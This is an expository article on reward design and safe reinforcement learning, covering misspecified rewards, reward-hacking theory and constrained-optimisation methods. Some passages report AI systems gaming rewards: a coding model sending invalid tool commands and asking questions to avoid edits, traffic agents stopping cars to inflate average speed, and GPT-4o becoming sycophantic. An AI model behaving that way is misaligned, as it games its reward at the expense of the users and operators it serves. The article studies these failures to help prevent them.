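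An SLO is a threshold. Raising $\alpha$ only changes how much utilisation must rise to offset extra latency, and no value below 1 turns this smooth trade into a threshold. At $\alpha = 0.9$, a latency of 101 ms still earns a higher reward than 100 ms if it raises utilisation by more than nine percentage points. That trade may be sensible if the target is a rough guide, but not if the provider owes customers a refund for every breach.

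$SP$ also becomes less sensitive to latency as latency rises. An increase from 100 to 125 ms lowers it by 0.2, but an increase from 400 to 500 ms lowers it by only 0.05. The policy therefore gains least from speeding up a service when users are waiting longest.

FIRM still had 9 times fewer SLO violations than one rule-based autoscaler and 16 times fewer than another in tests on four sample applications. But neither paper's table of training parameters includes $\alpha$, so anyone who reuses the reward has to choose its most consequential number themselves.

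Weights can also be hard to read. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) trains a data-centre cooling controller with the reward

$$r = -\alpha\,\omega\,\frac{E}{E_{\max}} - \beta\,(1-\omega)\,\frac{\sum \Delta T}{T_{\max}}$$

where $E$ is electrical power and $\sum \Delta T$ adds up how far two server zones are outside the band from 20 to 26 °C. With $\omega = 0.5$, energy and temperature seem to count equally. But $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.005, so the energy coefficient is 200 times the other. Cutting power by 1% of $E_{\max}$ makes up for a total deviation of twice $T_{\max}$. If $T_{\max}$ were 1 °C, that would be 2 °C, and if it were 10 °C, it would be 20 °C. A facility manager could judge the trade in that form, but could hardly judge it from three constants.

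### A missing term

*DCcluster-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for scheduling work across several data centres, gives a simplified reward for its cooling agent. The reward penalises total power and adds a small penalty for setpoints near the ends of the permitted range. A larger penalty for overheated air inside the data centre is optional. Without this penalty, the reward does not measure how hot the servers get. If a fan behind one rack fails while the setpoint is moderate, the agent scores as well as it would with every rack cool, provided total power is the same.

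The missing quantity is often an effect on a different machine or an expense in a different budget. BCOOLER's reward left out the building's fans. In the simulation by Wong's team, the agent switched chillers every five minutes, and its reward did not penalise the wear. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the example of a drone that is rewarded for hovering near the users it serves, even as its battery runs dangerously low.

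### A measurement that the policy can influence

In the original FIRM design, the latency ratio defaults to 1, a perfect score, when no message reaches a service. This is reasonable for an idle service, but a service also gets a perfect score when an overloaded program upstream drops every request before it arrives. FIRM's developers counted dropped requests separately and found up to eight times fewer than with the rule-based autoscalers, so there is no sign that their policy exploited the default. Even so, rules for filling in missing data are part of the reward, but designers seldom review them with the rest of it.

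Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran into this problem in production. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. The system turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version as often as every five hours.

Composer works partly by sending commands to tools, for example to read a file. The team at first discarded any training example with an invalid command, so sending one could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to send invalid commands when it was likely to fail at the task. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

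Another fault in the reward discouraged Composer from editing code. Part of the reward depended on the code it changed, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The team noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

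Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users object when the model doesn't help them. They write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. In both cases, the reward failed to capture that. If the data pipeline deletes the failures, users' objections never reach the training. The method as a whole still gave useful results. In a comparison with live users, the model's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post doesn't report how much either fault harmed users before the fix.

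### Too short a horizon

A reward can measure the right things and still produce bad decisions if training gives too little weight to the future. FIRM uses a discount factor of 0.9 with one-second steps, so a reward ten seconds away counts 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward one minute away counts 0.2% as much. This suits FIRM's actions, since changing a resource limit takes less than 50 milliseconds and starting a new container from scratch takes about two seconds. The same setting would be a poor choice for shutting down physical servers that need five minutes to restart, because training would give almost no weight to a server shortage that came minutes after the saving.

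Qiu's team raised the discount factor to 0.99 in its version. Longer horizons make training harder because more of what happens after an action is unrelated to it. Some effects lie beyond any practical horizon, such as a compressor wearing out in twelve years instead of fifteen. The designer then has to penalise the cause immediately, for example by subtracting from the reward at each start, and has to guess the weight of that penalty too. The switching penalty that failed in Wong's simulation was of this kind.

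### More capable agents, worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when an agent gets better at pursuing a wrong reward. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks (motorway traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained agents on them, and scored the agents on a separate reward designated as the true one. They increased the size of the neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. In some tasks they also varied the training time, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.

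In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a ramp, and the agent controls a few of them. The aim was to minimise average journey time, but the agent was rewarded for a proxy, high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp, so the people there never arrived. This raised the average speed because most of the cars were on the motorway, where traffic then flowed freely.

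For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those five cases it fell abruptly, when behaviour changed at a certain network size with little warning. An operator who has run a small network safely for a year therefore has only weak evidence that a larger one with the same reward will be safe. Better equipment can also lower the true reward. When the researchers let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed roughly the same but the true reward fell.

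Rewards with the wrong weights caused harm in one of four cases, compared with four of five for rewards that measured the wrong quantity or measured it in only part of the system. This fits the idea that a missing term is worse than a badly weighted one, but nine hand-written examples are weak evidence. The Atari reward with the wrong weights, counted here as harmless, also caused harm with longer training.

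The count of failures also depends on which reward the researchers treated as the true one. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues scored this as a failure because their true reward was the patient's total cost. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed this in the same task, making health the true aim and putting the price of insulin in the proxy, a choice many patients would agree with.

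In most of the cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, and agents still exploited the difference between them. So an operator can't approve a reward just because it correlated with the true reward in last year's logs.

### What the theory proves

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call two rewards *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

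$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves the proxy and worsens the true result. The two rows of the FIRM example are such a pair, for any operator who would rather meet the target.

Their main theorem covers policy sets that include every stochastic policy. Over such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant, giving every policy the same return. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Small changes to the policy can shift these frequencies in every feasible direction, so if two non-constant rewards rank policies differently, some small shift will raise one return and lower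 the other. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because small shifts are still possible among them.

So no real simplification of an operator's aim is safe against every possible policy. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find a harmful policy. Nor does it imply that the harm will be large, because a disagreement of any size between the proxy and the true reward makes the pair hackable. The definition is also symmetric, so it includes policies that do badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which training is unlikely to reach. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. They also note that people have usually avoided hacking in practice.

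If the set of policies is finite, however, there is always a safe proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward, although it need not be a simpler version of the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms, one of which is the attic. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms is safe, because a plan that scores higher than another on it never cleans fewer rooms in total. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

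An operator could use this by letting RL choose among, say, twenty complete operating schedules that engineers have approved. The theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and the operator may have picked a different one. But with only twenty schedules, engineers can compare the proxy's ranking of them with their own.

### Limits in place of weights

The simplest fix for the FIRM example is to require a latency of at most 100 ms and maximise utilisation within that limit. This rules out the option that misses the target and removes the need to choose $\alpha$. BCOOLER's state constraints work in much the same way. The usual formal version is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the policy maximises reward while keeping the expected total of some cost below a limit.

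Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from the reward to the constraints. They are partly right, since BCOOLER's team had to repair limits that contradicted one another, and a latency limit that ignores dropped requests is as easy to exploit as a latency reward. But people who run a plant usually know its limits better than they know how to weigh one goal against another. A facility manager can say that supply water must stay at or below 45 °F without knowing how many kilowatt-hours a degree is worth.

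A limit also changes where the policy operates. If energy use falls as the water gets warmer, the best policy runs right at the temperature limit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, reports similar behaviour in agents trained to play the board game Diplomacy. Expert players keep a wide safety margin to get consistent results, while the agents achieved higher expected scores by using up that margin. A limit that worked for human operators, who rarely went near it, may therefore need to be tighter for an RL policy.

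### Staying close to the incumbent

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a remedy that allows for an imperfect proxy reward $\tilde R$. They require only that $\tilde R$ has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that a reference policy $\pi_0$ visits. For an operator, $\pi_0$ would naturally be the incumbent controller. They define reward hacking as optimising a policy for the proxy and getting a lower true reward than $\pi_0$, in which case the operator would have done better to keep the old controller.

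Their theorem puts a floor under the change in true reward:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, scaled to an average per step, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under $\pi_0$. The term $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. It is zero if they match and grows fast when the new policy spends time where the old one rarely did. The remedy is to train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

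Suppose $\rho$ is 0.9 and the incumbent policy spends 1% of its time in some range of conditions. If the new policy spends 2% of its time there and otherwise behaves the same, the square-root term is about 0.04, and almost any gain on the proxy implies a real one. If it spends 20% there, the term is about 0.83, so the proxy has to rise by more than 0.83 standard deviations before the floor on the real gain is above zero.

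The team tested the penalty on Pan's traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations, among others. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and values closer to zero are better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
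| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three tasks. It also achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. These figures are for the best penalty strength the researchers tried, which they could identify because they knew the true reward. An operator who can't measure the true reward has to guess the strength. The strength suggested by the theorem depends on $\rho$, which someone has to estimate by measuring the true reward on at least a sample of the incumbent's operation.

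A version that is easier to compute, which penalises differences in actions, did not improve on the reference policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Giving slightly less insulin at every step is a small change in action, but over hours it moves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Small changes also accumulate in buildings and tanks, so their operators should compare temperatures and levels as well as commands.

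Staying close to the incumbent policy is a drawback when that policy is poor. In Rawat's pricing simulation, the best policy spent 75% of its time in conditions that made up 1% of the log. With $\rho$ at 0.9, the square-root term for that policy would be at least 3.2, so this method would strongly discourage choosing it.

The floor also disappears if the new policy reaches states that the incumbent never visited. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the earlier method's worst-case protection weak. They train the policy to do as well as it can under the worst possible true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gave better worst-case results than the earlier method in five test environments. But a correlation measured on the incumbent's operation gives no information about states the incumbent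 never visited, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

Operators can also use a policy's distance from a trusted policy as an alarm. Pan and colleagues built three detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one, and measured how often each gave a harmful policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Every detector was right less than 60% of the time on at least one of five tasks, although the best results were close to 90%. An operator wouldn't know in advance which detector suits the plant.

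### Metrics kept out of training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. FIRM's developers did this. Every 200 training episodes, they deliberately caused faults and timed how long the controller took to end the resulting SLO violations. As the reward rose, the average time fell to 1.7 seconds, which is good evidence that the reward reflected real performance in those tests. Monitoring only the reward would not detect this type of failure. AWARE, for example, starts retraining when recent rewards fall or fluctuate too much, so it would not retrain a policy that earns a high and steady reward by missing its latency target.

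A held-out metric works only if it measures the behaviour that goes wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check.

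The tests before release generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. However, that comparison relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had gone into the reward, so it was a poor check on a model trained to get them. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after release.

Held-out metrics also become less reliable with use. If engineers reject every version that does badly on a metric and release the ones that do well, the metric gradually becomes part of what they optimise. This happens sooner for a team that releases a new version every few hours than for one that retrains twice a year.

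### Human review of surprising gains

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the metrics and later called that the wrong decision. It now allows such judgements to block a release even when the metrics look good.

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good decisions. One of AlphaGo's developers recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that in 2016 the Go program played a move so strange that professional players suspected its operator of an error. The move turned out to be excellent. A reviewer who rejects whatever looks odd will reject some of the improvements that RL was meant to find.

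Reviewers can do better by asking where a gain comes from. Engineers could trace BCOOLER's saving from colder condenser water to the chillers, so it passes this test. If a controller appears to save 10% and no machine on the site can account for it, the engineers should check the meters and the reward before accepting the figure. Tracing a gain takes hours of skilled work for each change, so it suits a cooling plant that gets a new policy every few months much better than a model that gets a new version every five hours.

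## Stating the limits and training a policy to respect them

An operator's rule such as "keep the server room at or below 27 °C" may mean that the room must never get warmer than that, or only that it shouldn't stay warmer for long. Engineers have to choose one precise meaning before training a policy to respect the rule, and some of the usual choices allow behaviour that the operator would never accept.

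### What each kind of limit allows

Engineers start by defining a *cost*, a number that measures how badly each step breaks the rule. For the server room, it could be the number of degrees above 27 °C times the length of the step in hours. An hour at 28 °C then has a cost of one degree-hour. Here $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$ and $C$ is the total over a day.

Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of limiting such a cost. The first three rows of this table cover most of the differences between them. The fourth row comes from finance.

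| Form | Formula | Meaning for the server room |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | The average day has at most $d$ degree-hours |
| Limit at every step | $P(c_t \le \xi) = 1$ for all $t$ | No step ever costs more than $\xi$ |
| Probability of violation | $P(C > b) \le \delta$ | At most a share $\delta$ of days exceed $b$ degree-hours |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | $\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C) \le d$ | The worst share $q$ of days average at most $d$ degree-hours |

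Suppose the limit is a daily mean of 1 degree-hour, and a policy causes 0.1 degree-hours on nine days in ten and 9 on the tenth. Its mean is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.99, so it meets the limit even though the 9 degree-hours on the tenth day could be a full hour at 36 °C.

A rule that at most 5% of days may exceed 1 degree-hour rejects this policy. A rule that allows 10% of days accepts it, and would also accept 90 degree-hours on the tenth day, because it counts bad days and ignores how bad they are. CVaR includes the size of the violation:

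$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C) = \min_z \left\{ z + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C - z, 0)\right] \right\}$$

The best $z$ is the threshold that separates the worst share $q$ of days from the rest, and the second term adds the worst days' average excess over that threshold. For the worst 10% of days, $z$ is 0.1 and the result is 0.1 + 8.9 = 9, far above a limit of 1. Even the nine good days violate a limit of zero cost at every step, since the room is slightly too warm at some point on each of them.

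Sometimes the operator has promised an average. An SLO that 99% of requests finish within 100 ms limits the average miss rate to 1%, so the expected-total form fits it exactly. But the SLO has the same weakness, because a service with even traffic could exceed 100 ms on every request for seven hours in a month and still meet it.

Many papers discount future costs in the same way as future rewards, which changes what a limit permits. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five-minute steps, overheating at the end of a day counts about 6% as much as overheating at the start, so a policy can meet the limit by moving violations to the evening. An operator who cares equally about all hours should leave costs undiscounted.

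The other choice is a substitute for limits on probability, which Wachi and colleagues describe as very hard to train on directly. Researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. That number is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so the substitute is safe, but it can be much stricter than the operator intended. If overheating usually lasts an hour, each incident counts as 12 five-minute steps. A limit of 0.05 expected steps a day then allows an incident on about 0.4% of days, rather than the intended 5%. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, derive a gradient for the probability itself, so a policy can train on it directly. They also prove bounds that favour this direct form, which gives up less reward for the same safety.

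### The constrained problem and its price

Formally, a CMDP adds one or more cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ to an MDP, with a limit $d_i$ for each. The task is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

where $J$ is again the expected return and $J_{c_i}$ is the expected total of cost $i$. This is the first form in the table, and most of the research uses it.

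The usual way to solve the problem is to turn each limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \left(J_{c_i}(\pi) - d_i\right)$$

Solving the constrained problem is the same as finding the policy with the highest $\mathcal{L}$ when the multipliers are chosen to make $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible for each policy. If a policy breaks a limit, raising that limit's multiplier can make the penalty arbitrarily large. If the policy meets every limit, $\mathcal{L}$ is smallest when the multipliers are zero, which leaves $J(\pi)$.

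Swapping the order makes the problem easier. With the multipliers fixed, maximising $\mathcal{L}$ is an ordinary RL problem with reward $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$, so any standard algorithm can handle it. Call the result $g(\lambda)$. It is never below the best return within the limits, and under conditions that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, its lowest value equals that return. Moving downhill on $g$ gives a simple update:

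$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_i + \alpha\,(J_{c_i}(\pi) - d_i)\right)$$

The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while there is room to spare.

A hypothetical plant has two settings. The normal setting uses 100 kW and has a constraint cost of 0, while the warm setting uses 80 kW and has a cost of 1. The mean cost may be at most 0.25. If the plant runs warm for a share $p$ of the time, it uses $100 - 20p$ kW on average at a mean cost of $p$. The lowest average power use within the limit is therefore 95 kW, at $p = 0.25$.

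With the reward equal to minus the power, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(p, \lambda) = -100 + (20 - \lambda)\,p + 0.25\,\lambda$$

Below $\lambda = 20$ the best policy always runs warm, and above 20 it never does. So $g$ falls from −80 at $\lambda = 0$ to −95 at $\lambda = 20$, then rises. Its minimum matches the 95 kW found directly.

The multiplier of 20 means that raising the limit by 0.01 would save 0.2 kW. A facility manager who suspects that a limit is stricter than necessary can use this figure to decide whether a looser limit is worth arguing for.

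The example also shows why fixed penalties are hard to set. The plant always runs warm if the penalty is below 20 and never does if it is above 20. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result for a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle and had to stay inside a safe zone. With a penalty of 1 the robot ignored the zone, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

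### A limit that holds only on average

At $\lambda = 20$, all mixtures of warm and normal earn the same penalised reward, so the correct multiplier doesn't determine the correct policy. If training always finds the best policy for the current multiplier, it jumps between the two settings.

Suppose each round of training lasts a day, $\alpha$ is 4, the multiplier starts at 0 and ties go to normal. The plant runs warm for the first seven days, while the multiplier rises by 3 a day to 21. After two normal days it enters a four-day cycle with multipliers of 19, 22, 21 and 20, and runs warm on the first day of each cycle. Over a cycle the mean cost is exactly 0.25 and the mean power is 95 kW. But the cost on each warm day is four times the permitted mean, and the allowance goes unused on normal days. In the first four weeks the plant runs warm on 12 days of 28, so the mean cost is 0.43.

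An engineer who stops training keeps whichever of the two policies was in use that day. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) describes one remedy, which is to store every policy from training and draw one at random for each episode. This reproduces the average, but warm days still occur, at random. That is acceptable for a budget such as wear on a machine, where only the total matters.

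Kushwaha's team credits Eitan Altman's 1999 work with showing that a finite CMDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't change over time, though the policy may have to choose actions at random. In this example, it would run warm with probability 0.25 at every step. If engineers have a model of the plant and the model is small, they can find such a policy directly with a linear program. Its variables are the shares of time spent on each action in each state, and both the return and the costs are weighted sums of them. Larger plants need approximate methods, and researchers have spent years trying to stabilise the multiplier.

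### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every policy during training close to the limit, not just the last one. CPO calculates a new multiplier at every update instead of adjusting the old one.

CPO uses the *advantage* $A(s,a)$, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state, and a matching advantage $A_c$ for the cost. From policy $\pi_k$ it looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average advantage that satisfies

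$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s,a)\right] \le d \quad \text{and} \quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

CPO checks the first condition by predicting the new policy's cost from data that the old policy collected. That prediction is reliable only for similar policies, so the second condition limits how much the action probabilities may change. If no nearby policy satisfies the first condition, CPO ignores the reward for one update and only reduces the cost.

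The guarantee allows for error in the prediction:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the second term is about 140. If the cost never exceeds 1 per step, its discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound excludes nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update with a strict guarantee, but expect its steps to be too small to be useful.

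In practice CPO did much better than the bound. On the simplest tasks it kept the constrained quantity almost exactly at the limit, while the ordinary multiplier method often overshot or was too cautious. The four-legged robot, trained with the ordinary method, roughly met its limit for about 350 updates. Then it learned to run, and the constrained quantity jumped before the multiplier could adjust. A policy that has met its limits for a long time can break them as soon as it learns a behaviour that earns more reward.

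CPO did less well in later comparisons. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robots, found that multiplier methods were generally the safest, though they struggled to earn reward with robot arms. CPO and its relatives kept high rewards but became less safe on robots with many joints.

### Controlling the multiplier

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the ordinary Lagrange multiplier update adds up past violations, like the integral term of a PID controller. Integral control tends to oscillate when used on its own.

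The two-setting plant shows why. Neural networks learn gradually, so let training move the share $p$ of warm running a little at a time in the direction that raises $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\dot p = \eta\,(20 - \lambda), \qquad \dot\lambda = K_I\,(p - 0.25) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \ddot p = -\eta K_I\,(p - 0.25)$$

The last equation also describes a weight on a spring without friction, so the share swings around 0.25 and never settles. If the multiplier also includes a term proportional to the current violation, $K_P(p - 0.25)$, the equation gains the term $-\eta K_P\,\dot p$, which acts as friction and makes the swings die out.

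The full method sets

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the running sum of past excess and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost. The last term raises the penalty when costs are climbing, even if they are still within the limit.

Stooke's team tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move toward goals past hazards. They scored each run by adding up its cost above the limit throughout training, with no credit for rounds below the limit. In all four environments they plotted, the proportional term improved that score over a wide range of $K_I$. Without the proportional term, a very large $K_I$ also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

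Others have found these benefits hard to reproduce. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after a lot of tuning. In *LOCU* (2026), PID multipliers held costs steadily near the limits on a task with several connected limits, but only within a narrow range of controller gains. This sensitivity matters for plants, which can have many constraints. BCOOLER had 24 state constraints and would have needed a multiplier for each.

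*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) replaces PID with ADRC, another control engineering technique, which continuously estimates and compensates for everything that pushes the cost up or down, such as noise and changes in the policy. The paper reports up to 74% fewer violations and 89% smaller ones in benchmark tasks. The method uses a limit that starts at the policy's current cost and tightens gradually, so it deliberately tolerates violations early in training. This is harmless in a simulator but would be hard to justify in a live plant.

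Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address the same problem by changing how the multiplier is chosen. For a fixed policy, $\mathcal{L}$ is linear in $\lambda$, so the best multiplier is either zero or the largest value allowed. They change the objective so that the best multiplier can lie between these two values, and find it with a short numerical search. The method met the limit on mean cost in all six settings tested.

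A limit that must hold at every step seems to require a separate multiplier for each state. A neural network can supply these multipliers, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that using one makes the oscillation worse. The paper adds a term that responds immediately to violations.

### Smaller steps toward safety

Several recent methods no longer require each update to satisfy the limit immediately. In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) point out that a policy has no experience of where the limits lie early in training, so forcing it straight into the permitted region can destabilise learning. SafeMPO first solves a simplified problem, without a neural network, whose solution is guaranteed to be closer to the permitted region than the current policy. It then trains the network to imitate that solution and repeats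 the process.

If each round removed a quarter of the excess, an excess of 8 would fall to 6, then 4.5, and after ten rounds to about 0.45. Mattick and colleagues prove that methods of this kind converge to the safe region, and report that even the simplest version matches or beats carefully tuned alternatives. Violations can still occur before convergence, and the policy that runs the plant is the network's imitation, so its safety depends on how good the imitation is.

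Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025) use a similar idea in *SB-TRPO* for cost limits of zero. They find that existing methods often either keep violating these limits or become too cautious to do the task. In their method, each update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction and can use any remaining freedom to raise the reward.

Triple-Q, the algorithm of Wei, Liu and Ying, has the strongest theory. It is *model-free*, meaning that it learns values directly without first learning how the plant behaves. It keeps two value functions, $Q$ for the reward and $C$ for a "utility" that must reach at least $\rho$ per episode. A cost limit fits this form if utility is one minus the cost. The third component is a virtual queue $Z$, which grows when recent episodes fall short of $\rho$ and shrinks when they exceed it. At each step the algorithm picks the action with the highest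 value of

$$Q(s,a) + \frac{Z}{\eta}\,C(s,a)$$

$Z/\eta$ acts as the multiplier. The queue changes only once per block of episodes, so the value functions have time to adapt. Its target is slightly above $\rho$ as a safety margin.

Wei and colleagues prove that the total violation is zero after enough episodes, but this total is a net sum, so episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. By this measure, the four-day cycle of the two-setting plant has no violation, because three shortfalls of 0.25 offset one excess of 0.75, whereas by Stooke's measure it has a violation of 0.75 every four days. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, an overview of the field, Wei (2026) calls Triple-Q's learning violation-free, which operators could easily take to mean that no episode exceeds the limit.

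"Enough episodes" is also a very large number. The theorem requires

$$K \ge \left(\frac{16\sqrt{SAH^6\iota^3}}{\delta}\right)^5$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $\iota$ grows with the logarithm of $K$, and $\delta$ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the limit. For the two-setting plant with hourly steps and daily episodes, the formula gives more than $10^{50}$ days. Worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic, and in Wei's experiments the algorithm learned a safe policy quickly. But a plant that follows it for a year gets no protection from the theorem.

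### Costs during training, measured

*Saute RL* compares several methods on Car Goal, a task in which a simulated car drives past hazards to reach a series of goals. Its figures come from training, so they include the mistakes the car made while learning.

| Method | Task reward | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
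| Ordinary multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR with a multiplier | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The three methods that limit the mean were only a little safer than using no constraint. PID had the lowest mean of the three but the highest 99% quantile, so an operator who looked only at the mean would have chosen the method that did worst on bad days. Limiting CVaR reduced the mean by 95% and the reward by about 8%.

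Sauté, the paper's own method, adds the remaining cost allowance to what the policy observes, so the policy can become more careful as the allowance runs out. It aims to keep the total cost within the limit in every episode, and it did best in this comparison. Even so, a mean of 0.22 with a 99% quantile of zero implies that the worst 1% of cases had an average cost of at least 22. The comparison also covers only one task, and Sauté's own developers ran it.

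Researchers now often use Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of single- and multi-agent tasks that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built. These benchmarks are useful for ranking algorithms, but they are a limited guide to training on a real plant. One of Stooke's runs lasted 40 million steps, which would take 380 years on a chiller plant at five minutes a step.

### What holds while the policy is learning

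Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that limit the expected total cost and learn by acting. They credit only one, DOPE, with guaranteed safety during training. They credit five with a guarantee that applies only after convergence, and the other twelve, including CPO and the PID method, with neither. Achiam's team claimed that CPO nearly satisfies its constraints at every update, but Wachi and colleagues evidently did not count a bound that permits an excess of 140 as a safety guarantee.

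Guarantees that hold at convergence may not protect a live system during training. Stooke's team notes that the proofs need the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so training may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

For limits that must hold at every step, by contrast, seven of the eight algorithms in the survey's main group guarantee safety during training. They can do so because they assume more prior knowledge, such as a set of safe starting states or a model of how actions affect the constrained quantity. Some prior knowledge is necessary because a controller that knows nothing about a plant can't tell a harmless first action from a harmful one. Many of these methods check each action separately, as a safety filter does.

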